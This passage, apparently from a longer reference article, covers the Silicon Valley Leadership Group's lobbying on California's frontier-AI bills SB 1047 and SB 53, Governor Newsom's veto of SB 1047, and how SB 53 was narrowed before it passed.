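The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 8–1 on 14 April, but six days later it failed on a 3–3 tie in the Senate's privacy and technology committee. The committee allowed for a second vote, and Wiener planned to revive the proposal, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026). In late July, LegiScan's *CA SB1074* (2026) still listed 20 April as the date of the last action.

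## Lobbying on California's AI bills

SVLG opposed both of Senator Scott Wiener's bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. SVLG began its work on AI policy in 2023, with a set of voluntary principles and a new institute.

### Five principles and an institute

In May 2023 SVLG (2023) launched a Responsible AI Working Group, with Google and Johnson & Johnson as co-chairs, to "demystify" AI for policymakers and the public. Thomas acknowledged in SVLG's *SVLG CEO Emphasizes Need for Engagement with Policymakers on Responsible AI Framework* that generative AI "raises legitimate questions about its impact on our society". On 2 November the group published five principles for companies and lawmakers (SVLG, 2023):

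- Human-centred: designers should consider how people will use AI and how it will affect them, and should aim to preserve human control "as a final arbiter".
- Explainable outcomes: explanations of a system's results should "strive to be accurate" and suit the user, and people should know when AI is involved.
- Equitable: AI should avoid reinforcing unfair biases, and its training data should be rigorous and comprehensive enough for its purpose.
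- Secure: systems should keep out unauthorised users and protect sensitive information, with security checks at several levels.
- Risk mitigation: laws on AI should be balanced and should weigh the benefits of each use against its challenges.

The risk-mitigation principle is advice to lawmakers to focus on particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves, which became a central argument against SB 1047. Despite its name, it places no requirements on developers. The other principles apply to developers, but they are too loosely worded for anyone to show that a company had broken them.

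SVLG announced the Institute for California AI Policy (ICAP) in December 2023. According to the World Economic Forum, ICAP's founders wanted it to be the technology industry's "unified voice" on AI in Sacramento, and SVLG's charitable foundation formed it. The limits on lobbying by charities may be one reason so much of ICAP's work is education. Thomas expected other states to copy whatever California did. "What happens in California won't stay in California," he wrote that month in *A New AI Institute, GenAI's Cost Savings, and the EU AI Act*, an edition of his LinkedIn newsletter, SV-AI.

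SVLG (2024) expected more than a dozen AI bills that year and planned members-only meetings with the legislators who wrote the most important ones. It also planned a day for members to demonstrate their products to Sacramento leaders, visits for local officials from around the country, an expert advisory board, a fellowship and research on the future of technology jobs. The clearest result came from the fellowship, whose first two fellows worked with the Foothill–De Anza community colleges on a curriculum in AI and machine learning. SVLG now describes the curriculum as the first at that level in California.

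ICAP now calls itself a "trusted, non-partisan platform", according to SVLG's *Institute for CA AI Policy*. It holds roundtables for executives and, with the California Council on Science and Technology, runs an AI Academy that trains policymakers. It also studies how local governments use AI, and in June 2026 it published an assessment of AI policies in California's 58 counties and 25 largest cities, according to *SVLG Releases First-of-its-Kind Assessment of Local Government AI Adoption in California* (SVLG, 2026).

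### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered developers of models that took 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which also summarises the earlier bill. It would also have applied to derivatives of those models. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), included the spread of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, mass-casualty events and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

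Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, reasonable measures against critical harm and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep the results and put safeguards in place. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

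An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the list of models covered. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat offences.

On 27 August 2024 SVLG and seven other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) shows that the Assembly had not yet voted on it. The signatories included the Bay Area Council, the technology lobby NetChoice and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Wiener had already answered most of their arguments, because investors and companies had been making similar ones all summer.

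The signatories mainly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024). They thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control what customers did with a model, and wanted laws that punished the people who misused it. Wiener had told critics in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to carry out its safety evaluation or take steps against catastrophic risk. He also pointed to separate bills on deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, saying "you can't do everything in one bill" (Goldman, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, 2024).

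Wiener's answer meant that a developer who had taken proper precautions would not be liable just because a customer did something terrible. It left open how much precaution a court would consider enough, which companies could reasonably worry about. But punishing the culprit afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention when the crime is a biological attack.

The coalition also called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Wiener replied to this kind of criticism indirectly, saying the bill only required the safety testing that AI companies had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform", according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, a co-sponsor, answered more directly that people did not have to believe in a robot takeover to support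 the bill, because AI could also help hackers or foreign states disable critical infrastructure.

This was the weakest part of the coalition's case. The lack of a past catastrophe is weak evidence against a law meant to prevent the first one. The signatories also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that were right, it would not answer the concern about weapons, because a person could misuse skills a model already had. By June 2025, Newsom's own expert group had concluded that there was growing evidence of models contributing to weapons risks and to concerns about loss of control.

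The signatories' objection about cost and uncertainty was more specific. The bill tied its $100 million threshold to the average market price of cloud computing, but large customers negotiate private discounts, so the signatories thought an average would be "difficult to impossible" to determine. They also objected that a state agency could later change the definition of a covered model. Wiener called the measure a "light touch, basic safety bill" that would leave smaller developers alone, and he had dropped a proposed state oversight division. His reply didn't settle the pricing problem, but that problem mattered mostly for models close to the threshold, since a company spending $500 million would have known that the bill applied to it.

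Finally, the coalition warned that California would follow Europe into stagnation, and said some of the bill's requirements went beyond those of the EU's AI Act. The coalition did not estimate the cost. Wiener replied, in equally general terms, that "innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive".

The signatories complained that amendments had reduced CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers, to a feasibility study. Wiener said he had made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances while the state had a huge budget deficit.

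### Two different reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Thomas applauded the veto in SVLG's *Statement from SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on Veto of California AI Bill*. He feared the bill would have a "chilling effect" on responsible AI development and impose unnecessary burdens on companies working on medicine, disaster prevention or climate change. He added that SVLG had been "fully aligned with the aims of the proposal".

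That is hard to reconcile with the letter SVLG had signed a month earlier. The bill aimed to prevent catastrophic harms, which the signatories had dismissed as theoretical. They had also called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said amendments could not fix its basic problem. Thomas now objected to the bill "as written" and offered to help find a balanced approach. His language may have been gentler simply because he was no longer trying to stop a bill and was preparing to negotiate over the next one.

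Newsom's main reason, by contrast, was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model.

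Newsom and Thomas agreed that the bill might hold back innovation, and Newsom's interest in how people used AI was close to the coalition's view. Thomas thought the bill would burden companies too much, but Newsom also thought it might not protect the public enough. Regulating more models, including those of small companies, could address Newsom's objection but would not reduce the burden that concerned Thomas.

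Newsom also wrote in his veto message that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful companies, but Newsom had left open the possibility of another bill.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

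Thomas welcomed the group's interim report in March 2025. In SVLG's *Statement from Ahmad Thomas, CEO of SVLG*, he thanked Newsom for bringing the experts together and called for "evidence-based policymaking" and frameworks that would maximise AI's benefits and mitigate its risks. He did not say which of the report's ideas SVLG accepted.

The final report, published on 17 June, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach but did not endorse any bill, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53. SVLG was already on record against that bill when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took it up on 16 July. Thomas's praise for the interim report was therefore a poor guide to SVLG's position on legislation, though the two did not strictly conflict, since a group can support an expert inquiry and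 still dislike the bill that follows.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers publish a much simpler report. All frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law does not prescribe how safe a model has to be, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

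Legislators had narrowed the bill considerably by September 2025:

| Provision | Earlier version | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
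| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and barred local governments from regulating frontier models. One change between July and September made the bill broader by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

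SVLG's recorded position did not change after these concessions. The committee's analysis for 11 September listed SVLG as opposed outright, along with Chamber of Progress and three other business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet had registered the softer position of "oppose unless amended". The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before. SVLG may therefore have been less opposed to the final text than its listed position implies, though it had been opposed since at least July.

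Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that the bill would formalise what the company and other leading developers already did, and would keep competition from pushing them to cut back on safety and disclosure. Its support weakens any claim that the requirements were unworkable for frontier developers, though it does not show that every company would find compliance cheap.

The September analysis omits SVLG's reasons but gives those of the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who wanted the law to focus on a model's risk, regardless of the developer's revenue. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models had shown that a small developer could be influential, and noted that Newsom's expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer's size. They also wanted stronger trade secret protection, clearer rules for models modified by other companies, and 60 days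 to correct violations before any penalty. SVLG may have shared these concerns, but they don't explain why it took a harder line than the groups that raised them.

The clearest criticism of SB 53 from within SVLG came after the law took effect. Ziyang David Fan, who runs ICAP, credited it with providing "much-needed legal clarity" but called it a "high-cost compliance ceiling" in a brief for business leaders, *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future* (Fan, 2026). He warned that research needing large amounts of computing power might move to less regulated places, but he did not estimate the cost of compliance. For companies with revenue above $500 million, several of which already published documents like those the law requires, that cost alone is unlikely to drive research away.

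Fan also described the federal threat to state AI laws without taking a side. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold funding from states. Fan pointed out that overturning a state law would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, not just an executive order. He wrote that until then, California's choices would still matter and might become templates for other states.

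Thomas advised businesses to get involved while legislators were still drafting a bill, which he said worked better than "last-minute opposition". He thought policymakers often saw industry as interested only in avoiding regulation, while industry saw Sacramento as prone to overreach. SVLG's record on SB 1047 and SB 53 probably did little to change policymakers' view of industry.

### Thomas on catastrophic risk

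Thomas's newsletter, SV-AI, gives a better idea of his own thinking than SVLG's formal statements, because he writes it in the first person. But he still writes as SVLG's chief executive and uses the newsletter to promote the group's work.

In the December 2023 edition he had "a lot of questions" about the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. He worried that broad rules would slow innovation, that it was unclear how systems would be classified, and that the technology would advance faster than rules due to start in 2025. The Act assigns risk levels largely by a system's intended use, so his doubts about regulation extended beyond bills like SB 1047 that targeted the development of models.

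Three editions from 2023 and 2024 touch on advanced AI, but Thomas does not directly discuss catastrophic risk or alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) in any of them. In June 2024, SV-AI's *ChatGPT Passes Turing Test, OpenAI Co-Founder Launches New Venture* covered the launch of Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had started to put safety ahead of commercial products. Thomas commented on the business side, doubting that investors would give the founders the time they wanted unless they had raised a great deal of money. In the same edition, he called for companies to tell customers when they were dealing with AI and wrote that humans "remain critical" to ensuring that its output was accurate and responsible.

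Just before the November 2024 election, Thomas recommended an article on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Peter Leroe-Muñoz, SVLG's general counsel. Thomas's *AI National Security Memo, CA's Growing Innovation Economy, AI Combats Extreme Heat* described AGI as AI that learns and grows "beyond human-established parameters". He wrote that AGI often made people think of dystopian science fiction, but that if developed responsibly it could help solve problems such as climate change. He summarized the key as "managing growth strategically" so that people would always know how to use the technology for good. He did not explain how developers could keep control of such a system, or what they should do if they lost it.
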